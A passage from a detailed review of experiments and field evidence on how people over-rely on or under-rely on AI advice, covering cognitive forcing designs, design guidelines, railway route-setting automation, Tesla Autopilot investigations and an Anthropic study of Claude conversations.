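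Some people got the plain advice. Others also saw a sentence reminding them to verify it, or saw uncertain words highlighted in red and pink. A fourth group saw an argument that led towards the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. On the law school questions, the advice was wrong half the time. The table covers cases in which it differed from the person's first answer:

| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination |
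|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer hidden | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Hiding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced how often people took wrong advice. People also seemed to take right advice less often, but those falls were not significant. Only the reminder significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which divides the first percentage by the second. That result is fragile because its p-value was 0.04 and it was one of about a dozen similar comparisons. The reminder did not significantly improve the measure on the jars task. None of the changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

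Hiding the answer clearly increased under-reliance on the jar task, where the advice left out only the last step of the calculation. With plain advice, people moved at least slightly towards the AI's number in 91% of cases where this would help them and 85% of cases where it wouldn't. When they had to finish the calculation themselves, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people ignored the advice because they thought it wasn't worth the arithmetic.

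People spent much longer on the advice when the answer was hidden, but only slightly longer with the reminder. The reminder was the easiest of the three changes and had the best result, which suggests that a design need not be laborious for people to rely on AI appropriately. However, people rated the advice as less helpful with all three changes than without them.

They also judged their own decisions poorly. On the law school questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. Users may therefore be quite satisfied with a system that has just led them to make a mistake.

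All the groups in this experiment answered first, so the comparison shows what each change adds for people who have already thought about the question. People who go straight to a chatbot might benefit more from a reminder, or might not read it.

### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

An interface can require effort that has little to do with judging the answer. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made people draft their own response before it replied. Another answered only with questions. A third hid its answer again every 15 seconds, and a fourth showed its answer only while the user held down four keys near the corners of the keyboard.

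All six increased people's workload and frustration and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. On average, they also took longer than writing without AI. But people described the effort differently. One participant found the chatbot's questions "pretty helpful" for working out what to think about, but said the vanishing answers left them occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info".

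Frustration rose least with the chatbot that asked for a draft first. The chatbot that answered with questions most improved people's memory of what they had written, from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught errors, and people can remember a paragraph without having checked it.

Some effort on the task can also be unhelpful. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that many forcing designs withhold the AI's recommendation but still explain only that recommendation. A doctor who has to write down her own diagnosis first, and then sees only the case for the AI's diagnosis, gets no help with testing her own. She may have thought harder without being any better able to choose between the two.

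People may also lose useful advice if they never see the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on questions where the model had little confidence. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, and the other worked through smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. When the model's answer was right, the group that saw the two answers was 25 percentage points more accurate. The paper suggests that working through the parts carries less risk of over-reliance, but the groups did not differ significantly when the model was wrong.

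Delay is harder to classify. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait did not differ significantly from answering first, though fairly few people used each design, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. People could study the photograph while they waited, and Buçinca and colleagues expected them to form their own view and compare it with the AI's. A delay like this may encourage thinking, whereas hiding an answer that someone is already reading mostly interrupts them.

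### Getting used to the extra step

A forcing function may stop working once people are used to it. Bo and colleagues expect this to happen with their reminder, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, as operators do with false alarms. Their experiment could not test this, since participants typically finished in under ten minutes and saw only four pieces of advice. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the one on writing plans took about an hour.

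The AI in these experiments also made errors unusually often. It was wrong in a quarter of the meal questions, half of the law school questions and three of the five writing plans. If a system is wrong once in 100 answers, 99 of 100 forced checks find no error, and people have much more reason to rush through them.

Some people evaded the extra steps within a single session. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words and limited its replies to about half the length of the prompt. One participant padded ordinary requests with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the model's own earlier text. An office worker with a deadline would presumably find such tricks just as quickly. CoSLR's mandatory checkpoints are even easier to evade, because users can pass them with a single confirmation.

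The answer-first design has a similar weakness, because a user can type the first thing that comes to mind, copy the AI's suggestion and gain nothing from the exercise. Experimenters can discourage this by paying for correct answers, as Bo and colleagues did, but few employers pay bonuses for accurate first answers.

### Designs that help without much annoyance

Designs that make errors easier to find can reduce over-reliance without being as unpopular as forcing functions. In one of their maze studies, with 76 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money people would give up to have each explanation. People valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder. These were also the conditions in which explanations reduced over-reliance most.

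*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people looked for the shortest path through a network (264 participants) or corrected spelling and grammar (210 participants), with suggestions from an AI. Some saw a full explanation, and others saw a partial one that was meant to make them work out the rest. In both experiments, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People who saw partial explanations worked harder and caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw full ones.

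The coloured highlighting in the car-buying experiment also helped people without significantly lowering the ratings they gave. But in Bo and colleagues' experiment, people rated advice with highlighted words as less accurate and less helpful. Those highlights were scattered through a long argument and, unlike the car buyers, people could not ask a follow-up question about them.

Usability and appropriate reliance should therefore conflict mildly when a design can show people the AI's error, and more seriously when people must solve much of the problem to find it.

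### How a satisfaction score can pick the worse design

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) repeats the common view that forcing users to think before accepting advice reduces over-reliance but makes a system less usable and less satisfying. Even where that is true, lower satisfaction does not show that the design is worse, because users feel the effort of every forced check but benefit only when the advice was wrong and the check revealed it.

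Suppose an assistant gives an employee 200 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Each forced check takes half a minute. She catches half the errors when she checks and none otherwise, and each error she misses takes 30 minutes to fix later.

| When she has to check | Interruptions | Errors caught | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 300 minutes |
| Every answer | 200 | 5 | 250 minutes |
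| The 40 least certain answers, which include 6 errors | 40 | 3 | 230 minutes |
| 40 answers chosen at random, which include 2 errors | 40 | 1 | 290 minutes |

If the company asks her for a rating at the end of the day, she will probably prefer never checking, even though that wastes the most time. If she checked every answer, she would remember 200 interruptions, 195 of which changed nothing. She may never hear about the errors she missed, especially if a colleague has to fix them.

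The third row resembles the remedy Buçinca and colleagues propose, which is to use forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. It saves time and interrupts users only a fifth as often. But it depends on knowing which answers are doubtful, and the last row shows how much of the benefit disappears when the system's uncertainty is uninformative.

Low ratings still matter if they lead people to give up a good system. An employer can require staff to use a system, but a member of the public who finds a health chatbot tedious will open another one, which may be less accurate and have no checks.

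People can also give higher ratings to a design that demands too much effort. In the experiment on writing plans, people rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either prompt alone. However, the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with either prompt alone or no prompt, and people found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt. They may have taken the feeling of thinking hard as a sign that they were checking well.

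## Studies of user-centred design methods and guidelines

User-centred design ought to keep teams from choosing designs by satisfaction alone, because designers watch what people do as well as asking what they like. But the experiments described so far compared finished interfaces, so they provide little evidence about whether the design process itself leads people to rely on AI systems appropriately.

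### Where errors drop out of the design cycle

Suppose a charity wants an AI assistant that helps its advisers work out which benefits a client can claim. A design team might carry out ISO's four activities like this:

- The team watches advisers at work and learns that they have ten minutes per client and search three websites.
- It sets requirements, such as finding an answer within a minute and without training.
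- It sketches some screens and builds a prototype.
- It gives eight advisers ten typical questions and records how many they complete, how long they take and how satisfied they are. It then fixes whatever confused them and tests again.

The team can do all this well and still not learn what advisers do with a wrong answer. It will probably choose questions the assistant answers correctly, because a wrong answer would disrupt a session meant to find confusing buttons. An adviser who copies every answer without reading it will then complete all ten tasks quickly and correctly. Measuring accuracy as well would not reveal over-reliance if the system is always right. The people who tested NASA's Playbook also never saw a faulty version.

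Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, point out that some design advice concerns what happens when an AI system is wrong, so researchers have to include errors when they evaluate that advice. This is hard to do in ordinary use because designers cannot easily predict or cause errors, so simulating them is more practical.

### Testing with known errors

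The charity's team could keep its design cycle and change the last step:

1. Collect mistakes that the assistant has really made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.
2. Mix them with right answers, without telling the advisers which are which.
3. Record whether advisers accept each answer, and count right and wrong answers separately.
4. Tell the advisers afterwards which answers were wrong, so that nobody passes one on to a client.

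The team also needs a requirement to test against, such as "advisers accept at least 90% of right answers and at most 20% of wrong ones". Without one, a team under pressure can call almost any result acceptable.

Everett's altered voting machines were a test of this kind, and they exposed a problem that the machines' excellent usability ratings had hidden.

The main practical difficulty is the number of people required. If eight advisers each see two wrong answers, the team observes only 16 decisions about wrong answers. If advisers accept half of all wrong answers in the long run, a test of that size could easily produce an acceptance rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Sixteen decisions are enough to reveal that a particular error is hard to see, but too few to compare two designs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 40%, the team would need about 95 decisions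 for each design, or 48 advisers who each see two wrong answers. It would need somewhat more in practice, because two decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

The test may also make people look more careful than they are, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. Advisers who see two wrong answers in ten may become more suspicious than they would with an assistant that is wrong once in 50 answers.

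### Medical staff who designed their own explanations

In a project published in 2021, researchers at Bournemouth University made trust calibration the goal of user-centred design. They built a mock-up of an AI tool that recommended confirming or rejecting prescriptions. Sixteen doctors and pharmacists from three British organisations each worked through ten cases with it, thinking aloud. Some of the recommendations were wrong. The tool gave five kinds of explanation for its recommendations, such as the facts that had influenced them most or a similar earlier case.

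Many participants skipped the explanations or misapplied them. Some found them complicated or repetitive, and some felt that reading them got in the way of the task. One participant "was not really interested in reading the explanation" because she did not expect to learn anything from it.

Eight other medical experts then took part in two online design sessions of about two hours each. They discussed the problems from the first phase, sketched their own interfaces and criticised each other's ideas. The researchers grouped the resulting techniques under four headings:

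| Technique | Examples |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | A short summary, with the details one level down |
| Control | Reordering or grouping the reasons, hiding minor ones, asking "what if" questions |
| Cues | Colour coding, dates on earlier cases, a note that an expert has validated the explanation |
| Adaptation | More detail for complicated cases, less for simple ones |

Most of these would make explanations quicker to read, which could help people check them, but some could easily work against calibration. One participant thought the note about expert validation would be "handy to make people trust the explanation", but the same note could appear beside a wrong recommendation. The researchers also warned that people who can choose which reasons to see may make biased judgements.

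From both phases, the researchers derived five principles: engage users, disrupt their habits, guide their attention, add friction, and support training and learning. Friction, such as a warning to someone who has spent very little time on an explanation, works much like a cognitive forcing function. The participants had mostly sketched ways to finish faster, whereas the researchers proposed friction because they saw people skip explanations. In this study, observing users was therefore more useful for calibration than asking them what they wanted.

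The researchers did not test whether the new designs improved reliance, and wrote that doing so would require further work, possibly experiments. A good next step would be to give one group of pharmacists the original mock-up and another group a redesigned version, with the same wrong recommendations in both.

### Appropriate trust as a goal for designers

Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design*, studied designers instead of users. They held three workshops with 13 master's and PhD students who were working on AI projects, eight with a background in industrial design and five in technical fields. The students planned how to develop an imaginary AI system to help patients and family doctors manage diabetes. They listed everyone with a stake in the system and mapped the design process from the first idea to maintenance.

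Degachi and colleagues found that the students understood appropriate trust in three ways. The first was ethical development, which included privacy and giving patients a say. The second was communicating what the system can do, where it may fail and what happens to people's data. The third was interactivity, such as letting people correct the system or choose how much it tells them.

These ideas would change the design process, for instance by bringing in patients' organisations early and training people to understand AI. But they extend "appropriate trust" well beyond the accuracy of the system's advice. A diabetes app could protect patients' data well and still recommend the wrong diet. Patients would then be right to trust the app with their records but not to rely on its dietary advice, and a single goal of appropriate trust could hide that difference.

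The students also often justified a feature by saying it would increase trust. One wanted to report wrong analyses to "have more trust it will do right the next time". That trust is appropriate only if the developers use the reports to improve the system.

The workshops produced no working system, and nobody measured reliance. Degachi and colleagues suggested that designers look for cases where people use AI tools inappropriately or unexpectedly. This is similar to testing with known errors, but designers who wait for such cases to turn up will miss the errors that nobody notices.

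### Guidelines for what to tell users

Most design teams have no time for workshops on what trust means and may use published guidelines instead. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research to 18. It excludes "build trust" as too vague to design for directly, and keeps guidelines that a designer could check by looking at an interface.

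The first guideline is "Make clear what the system can do". Microsoft's guidance of the same name gives the example of a fitness tracker that counts steps but cannot track cycling. The second is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", so that users know how often it may make mistakes. The same tracker might miss some steps on hills. In Lee and See's terms, the first should help with functional specificity and the second with calibration. Amershi and colleagues originally had a single guideline about setting appropriate expectations. Even after they split it and revised the wording, 5 of 11 experts found the two guidelines hard to tell apart.

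In the main evaluation, 49 design practitioners looked for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. The guideline to make clear how well a system works was among those that were relevant but not widely followed. One practitioner complained that a navigation app never showed on arrival how its predictions compared with the actual result. Showing this would let drivers learn how much to trust its estimates.

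Another practitioner thought a music service followed the guideline by writing "we think you'll like". This is a much weaker kind of help, because the phrase tells users that the service may be wrong but not how often, and it is the same for good and bad recommendations.

The evaluation showed that practitioners could mostly understand the guidelines and find uses for them, but it did not test whether users accept fewer wrong answers from products that follow them. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, has given more than one reason for following the second guideline. Its *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* mentions both over-trust and under-trust, while its *How to better design AI* presents setting expectations as a way to prevent frustration and dissatisfaction. A team aiming to prevent dissatisfaction could stop once users were content, even if they still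 trusted the system too much or too little.

### Testing the guidelines with written scenarios

Li and colleagues tested how each guideline affects users' opinions. Participants read descriptions of two fictional products, one that followed a guideline and one that broke it, then rated both and chose between them. Some participants read that the products worked well most of the time, and others that they did so only sometimes. Sixteen of the 18 surveys were usable, with 1,043 participants in total, and 87% of participants preferred the product that followed the guideline.

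One of the two failed surveys tested the guideline on how well a system works. A fictional slide editor introduced its suggestions with either "Here are designs you might like" or "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 people, 22 could not tell the two descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. The survey therefore could not show the effect of following the guideline, but it suggests that hedging like the music service's is too subtle for most people to learn anything about errors from it.

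The survey on making clear what a system can do had better but still mixed results. Of 64 people, 55 preferred a presentation coach that listed what it gave feedback on, such as speaking speed and filler words. The list had no statistically significant effect on trust or any other rating. Although the researchers had tried not to overstate the coach's abilities, twelve people took the list to mean that the feedback would be more detailed, which suggests that a clear description can raise expectations as well as limit them.

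For most guidelines, the effect on ratings did not differ measurably between products that worked well and products that worked only sometimes, so these results provide no evidence that following the guidelines improves calibration. In the survey on explanations, 64 of 65 people preferred the spreadsheet that explained its recommendations, and the explanations raised trust slightly more when the product was worse. That difference was very small, and with only about 30 people at each level of performance, the surveys could have missed other modest differences.

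*Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), an analysis of the same data, leaves out the products' performance because performance substantially changed the effect of only one guideline, the one on learning from users' behaviour. Li and colleagues found that when a product performed poorly, learning from its users made up for some of the lost confidence. The regained confidence is reasonable if the product improves, but otherwise it is over-trust.

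Written scenarios take few resources and let researchers compare ideas before anyone builds them. But they leave out the hardest part of calibration, which is working out how well a product performs from answers whose errors users may not notice. The participants read how well each product worked and had no output to accept or reject.

### Preparing people for an assistant that is often wrong

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) had people use a working assistant that highlighted email sentences that seemed to ask for a meeting and offered to add the meeting to the calendar. People in early trials had expected about 75% accuracy, so the researchers set it at 50% to make the assistant disappoint its users.

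The researchers designed three ways to prepare people: a dial showing the 50% figure, examples of how the assistant classified sentences, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. They refined these over several rounds with feedback from outside users, so the work was a small case of user-centred design.

The first experiment analysed answers from 116 people. Those who saw the dial rated the assistant's accuracy at about 68% on average, compared with 79% for those who did not. The dial brought expectations closer to the truth, but those who saw it still overestimated the assistant's accuracy by 18 percentage points just after reading the correct figure.

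In the second experiment, 325 people dealt with 20 emails each, using one of two versions of the assistant. Both were right on ten emails, but they made different kinds of mistake:

| | Version with more false alarms | Version with more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting requests it found | 5 of 7 | 5 of 13 |
| Highlights that were wrong | 8 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy as people rated it afterwards | 71% | 58% |
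| Acceptance (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

"Acceptance" here is an average of ratings such as whether people would use the assistant and found it helpful. It does not measure how often they followed it. Kocielnik and colleagues think people preferred the version with more false alarms because ignoring a wrong highlight is easier than scheduling a meeting by hand. This is consistent with the number of missed requests people had to handle, which was eight with the other version and two with this one.

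Preparation significantly raised acceptance only with the version that missed more requests, from an average of 4.56 among people who had seen none of the three designs to 5.23 among those who had seen one. With the other version, the difference was not significant (6.02 without preparation, 5.57 with it). Preparation did not significantly change how accurately or quickly people dealt with the emails.

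Acceptance therefore improved in one version, and the dial improved people's estimate of the assistant's accuracy, but there is no evidence that anyone relied on the assistant more appropriately. Higher acceptance was not obviously good, because someone who looked only at the highlights in the version with more misses would overlook 8 of 13 requests. The slider increased acceptance most clearly, although the researchers had already decided which version each person would use, so moving it apparently did not change the assistant.

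The experiment was very nearly a test with known errors, because the researchers knew which ten emails the assistant had got wrong and their software recorded what people did with each email. They could have counted how often people scheduled a meeting nobody had asked for and how often they overlooked a request the assistant had missed. They reported only overall accuracy, which does not distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

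### Comparing one design process with another

A limited search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that compared a user-centred design process with another process and measured reliance. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them. Two recent papers on similar subjects address different questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares interface features, such as explanations, confidence levels and questions from the AI, for people choosing meals suitable for diabetics. *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a questionnaire to examine where conventional interface principles conflict with the needs of people who use AI recommendation systems.

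A proper trial would be expensive. Researchers would have to give the same AI model to perhaps 20 design teams and randomly assign each team a design process. They would then test all the finished products on new users, with the same known errors in each product. Each process would need more than one team, because a single team's product might be better only because the team had a better designer.

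Researchers could test part of the process more cheaply by giving teams the same dozen candidate designs for one system. Some teams would choose between them by the usual measures, and others by how often users accept the system's right and wrong answers. Researchers could then see how often the choices differ. Smallman and St. John's work on naval displays, in which users' preferences and performance diverged, suggests that they sometimes would. But this trial would test only the choice between finished designs, not whether watching users at work, or involving them from the start, leads a team to think of better ones.

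## Evidence from systems in everyday use

People who work with a system for years can learn its weaknesses far better than people who try it for an hour in an experiment. They also have other duties, and they or the people in their care suffer when something goes wrong. But researchers who study everyday use seldom know which of a system's outputs were wrong, and they usually cannot give half of the users a different interface to see what changes.

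### Railway signallers and automated route setting

For several decades, a program called Automated Route Setting (ARS) has set the routes of trains on parts of the British railway. It follows the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers watch the trains on screens and can switch ARS off, block it on one section of track, or set a route themselves before it does. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers judge from experience when to step in.

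Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 signallers at eight workstations, all of whom had used ARS for at least five years. A researcher sat with each signaller from 4:30 to 6:00 pm and recorded his activity every five seconds. The signaller then rated his agreement with 19 statements, including "I trust ARS".

On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time just monitoring and 9% intervening. Another 22% was "quiet time", which included reading newspapers, making tea and chatting with the researcher. Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently even though they handled nearly the same trains. Across all sessions, the share of time they spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%.

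Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. The first group trusted ARS more, and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, although laboratory studies had found the opposite.

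The two sets of findings conflict less than this suggests. Laboratory researchers often vary a system's reliability, so participants have differences to respond to. The signallers all used the same mature program and agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, so that shared opinion cannot explain why some intervened more than others. If half of the workstations had used a version that misrouted one train in ten, reliability would surely have affected how often the signallers intervened.

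The study also measured only how well signallers *thought* they understood ARS, and did not test whether they could predict its next route. The signallers who intervened less were also more likely to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not. Perhaps they meant that an experienced person can tell what it will do, or people who liked ARS rated it well on everything, as in the surveys of usability and trust.

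The groups differed on seven of the 19 statements, and chance alone would produce about one difference. Chance probably does not explain all seven, but a person's answers to similar statements tend to be related, so these are not seven separate findings. One afternoon may also be too short to classify a signaller, since one man intervened very different amounts on two days at the same workstation, although both days ran smoothly. The influence could also run in either direction, because a signaller who leaves ARS alone sees more of what it does and may come to understand it better.

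A signaller who intervenes to stop Automatic Route Setting (ARS) from holding an express train behind a slow one is relying on the system appropriately, although Balfe and colleagues treated interventions as disuse, or under-reliance. Researchers could tell good interventions from needless ones by replaying the same traffic in a simulator without the interventions and comparing the delays.

The signallers' opinions of ARS in different conditions are better evidence of calibration. They thought it worked well in normal running and badly during disruption, a distinction Lee and See would call specificity. They probably learned to make this distinction because ARS's mistakes are easy to see, as when a train waits at a red signal for no good reason. Their overall trust was neutral, yet only one of them chose not to use ARS during the observations.

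### A driving system that was easy to switch on

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road the whole time. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles.

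NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
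| The Tesla lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 |
| The driver turned off Autosteer by accident and the Tesla left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them it was visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could tell how drivers responded, they did not brake at all or braked only in the last second. These drivers had nonetheless passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention.

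NHTSA's investigators found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it, because it did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, but that its checks on their attention were weak. This mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers generally used words such as "assist" or "team" in their systems' names.

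### Easy to engage but hard to share control with

Autopilot was easy to engage, but other parts of its usability were poor. Its Autosteer feature resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off if they steered hard enough. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed on their own. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

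In 111 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. The car therefore held its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of Autosteer switching off.

These drivers were relying on Autosteer after it had stopped running. NHTSA considered their inattention a key factor along with the design, but a clearer signal that Autosteer had stopped might have prevented some of the crashes. Usability specialists would recommend such a signal. The Autopilot case therefore supports caution about making systems easy to start, but it does not show that better usability in general makes drivers rely on a system too much.

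### What crash reports cannot show

The reports are good evidence that some drivers relied on Autopilot when they should have been watching the road. They cannot show how common this was, because they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. Suppose Autopilot failed to respond to 10,000 obstacles, and drivers avoided all but 100. If 82 of those 100 drivers braked late or not at all, the reports would give a figure of 82%, even though fewer than 1% of all the drivers failed in this way. The figure could also be 82% if drivers had avoided only half of the obstacles.

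The number of crashes per mile is also uncertain. Tesla learns of crashes through its cars' mobile connections, mostly when they are severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off airbags. NHTSA therefore relied partly on the circumstances of individual crashes and did not base its case on comparing crash counts between makers. Tesla's own figures are still disputed. Senator Markey wrote in a June 2026 letter that Tesla appeared to have promoted its newer Full Self-Driving system with misleading and incomplete safety statistics (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

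Crash reports also cannot isolate the effect of usability, because drivers got Autopilot's name, easy engagement, strong steering and weak checks on their attention together. Someone who looks at a phone while Autopilot is on may trust it too much, but may also be bored or do the same in an ordinary car. The reports describe what drivers did, not how much they trusted the system. The driving-simulator studies described earlier did measure trust, but they did not show whether drivers watched the road.

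A fairer test would vary only how easy the system is to switch on. Tesla could give randomly chosen drivers a version that requires an extra step, leave the warnings unchanged, and record how long drivers in each group look away from the road.

### The recall and its remedy

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles for a software update, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the update would make visual alerts more prominent, add checks when drivers engaged Autosteer or used it away from controlled-access highways, and eventually suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to take responsibility for the driving. It would also make Autosteer simpler to switch on and off.

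Tesla made the system easier to use and, at the same time, added checks somewhat like cognitive forcing functions, so even a clear change in crashes afterwards would not show which of the two had caused it.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked, after identifying 20 crashes of updated vehicles (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, NHTSA, 2024). Tesla had also told the agency that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it. When NHTSA covered the cabin camera, it found that warnings began no differently after the update than before, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the agency also asked Tesla how it had used the science of human behaviour in designing Autopilot.

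Twenty crashes in four and a half months is between four and five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. The lower rate may not reflect a large improvement, because the two numbers are not really comparable. Cars received the update at different times, crash reports can arrive late, and the 20 may not have been a complete count.

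By January 2026, 2,007,492 vehicles, almost 99% of the recalled vehicles, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts software installations and does not measure whether drivers now watch the road.

### Driver assistance in 2026

Tesla no longer uses the name "Autopilot" for new cars in the United States. In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of the name was misleading, and by February 2026 Tesla had stopped using it to market cars in the state, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving.

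AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) reports that Tesla dropped the Autopilot name for new orders in the United States and Canada, while existing owners kept the software. This change will not clearly show whether a name affects trust, because Tesla also removed Autosteer from new cars, according to InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot*. Any change in how people drive those cars could be due to the missing function.

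The regulator is now examining Full Self-Driving, which still requires the driver's supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect that conditions such as sun glare or fog had impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

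Over many months, a driver can correctly learn that the car usually detects its surroundings well, but still have no way of knowing when it can't. More experience will not help if the system gives no sign when its performance drops. The pilots in the icing experiment did better because their display showed them the aid's confidence throughout each flight.

Another investigation concerns Teslas that may have broken traffic rules with Full Self-Driving engaged. Its scope, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), includes whether drivers get adequate warning of what the system is about to do.

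*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance for July 2026, four of them fatal. This was a record, but a raw count can rise simply because people drive more miles with the system on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them.

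First reports can also mislead. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). A month later, federal investigators said he had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

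### Checking in conversations with Claude

Companies that run AI assistants have records of how millions of people use them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for its *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026). A Claude model classified each conversation by whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or giving an example.

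In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more instructions than other users did, but checked less:

| What the user did | Difference when Claude made a product |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the result over several exchanges | +9.7 points |
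| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |

One possible reason is that a polished product looks finished, so people see less need to question it. Anthropic gives two others: facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a screen layout, and users may check the product elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The latter seems quite likely for code, because running it is often the quickest check. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers could give people the same legal analysis, with the same errors, as either a plain chat message or a formatted document.

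Users who refined their results were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation. But longer conversations also give people more chances to question the reasoning. A user with a 5% chance of doing so in each message would do so at least once in 14% of three-message conversations and 54% of fifteen-message conversations. This makes the finding about finished products more interesting, because those users refined their results more often but still checked less.

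The choice of conversations also affects the results. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out anyone who asked one question, copied the answer and left. Suppose 600 of 1,000 conversations end after one answer without any check, and users check a fact in 60 of the other 400. A study of the longer conversations would find checking in 15% of them, although it occurred in only 6% of all conversations.

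Other gaps make people look less careful than they are, because the chats don't show when someone checks an answer with a search engine or against their own knowledge. Anthropic also thinks its sample contains many early adopters, who may not be typical. It did not assess whether Claude's answers were right, so the data don't show whether people checked the answers that most needed checking.

A second Anthropic study, of more than a million conversations, found that experienced users get better results, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026). Practice may well teach people how to use Claude, but people who get poor results may also stop using it, which would leave experienced users for whom it had worked well from the start.

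### Similar chat windows, different reliability

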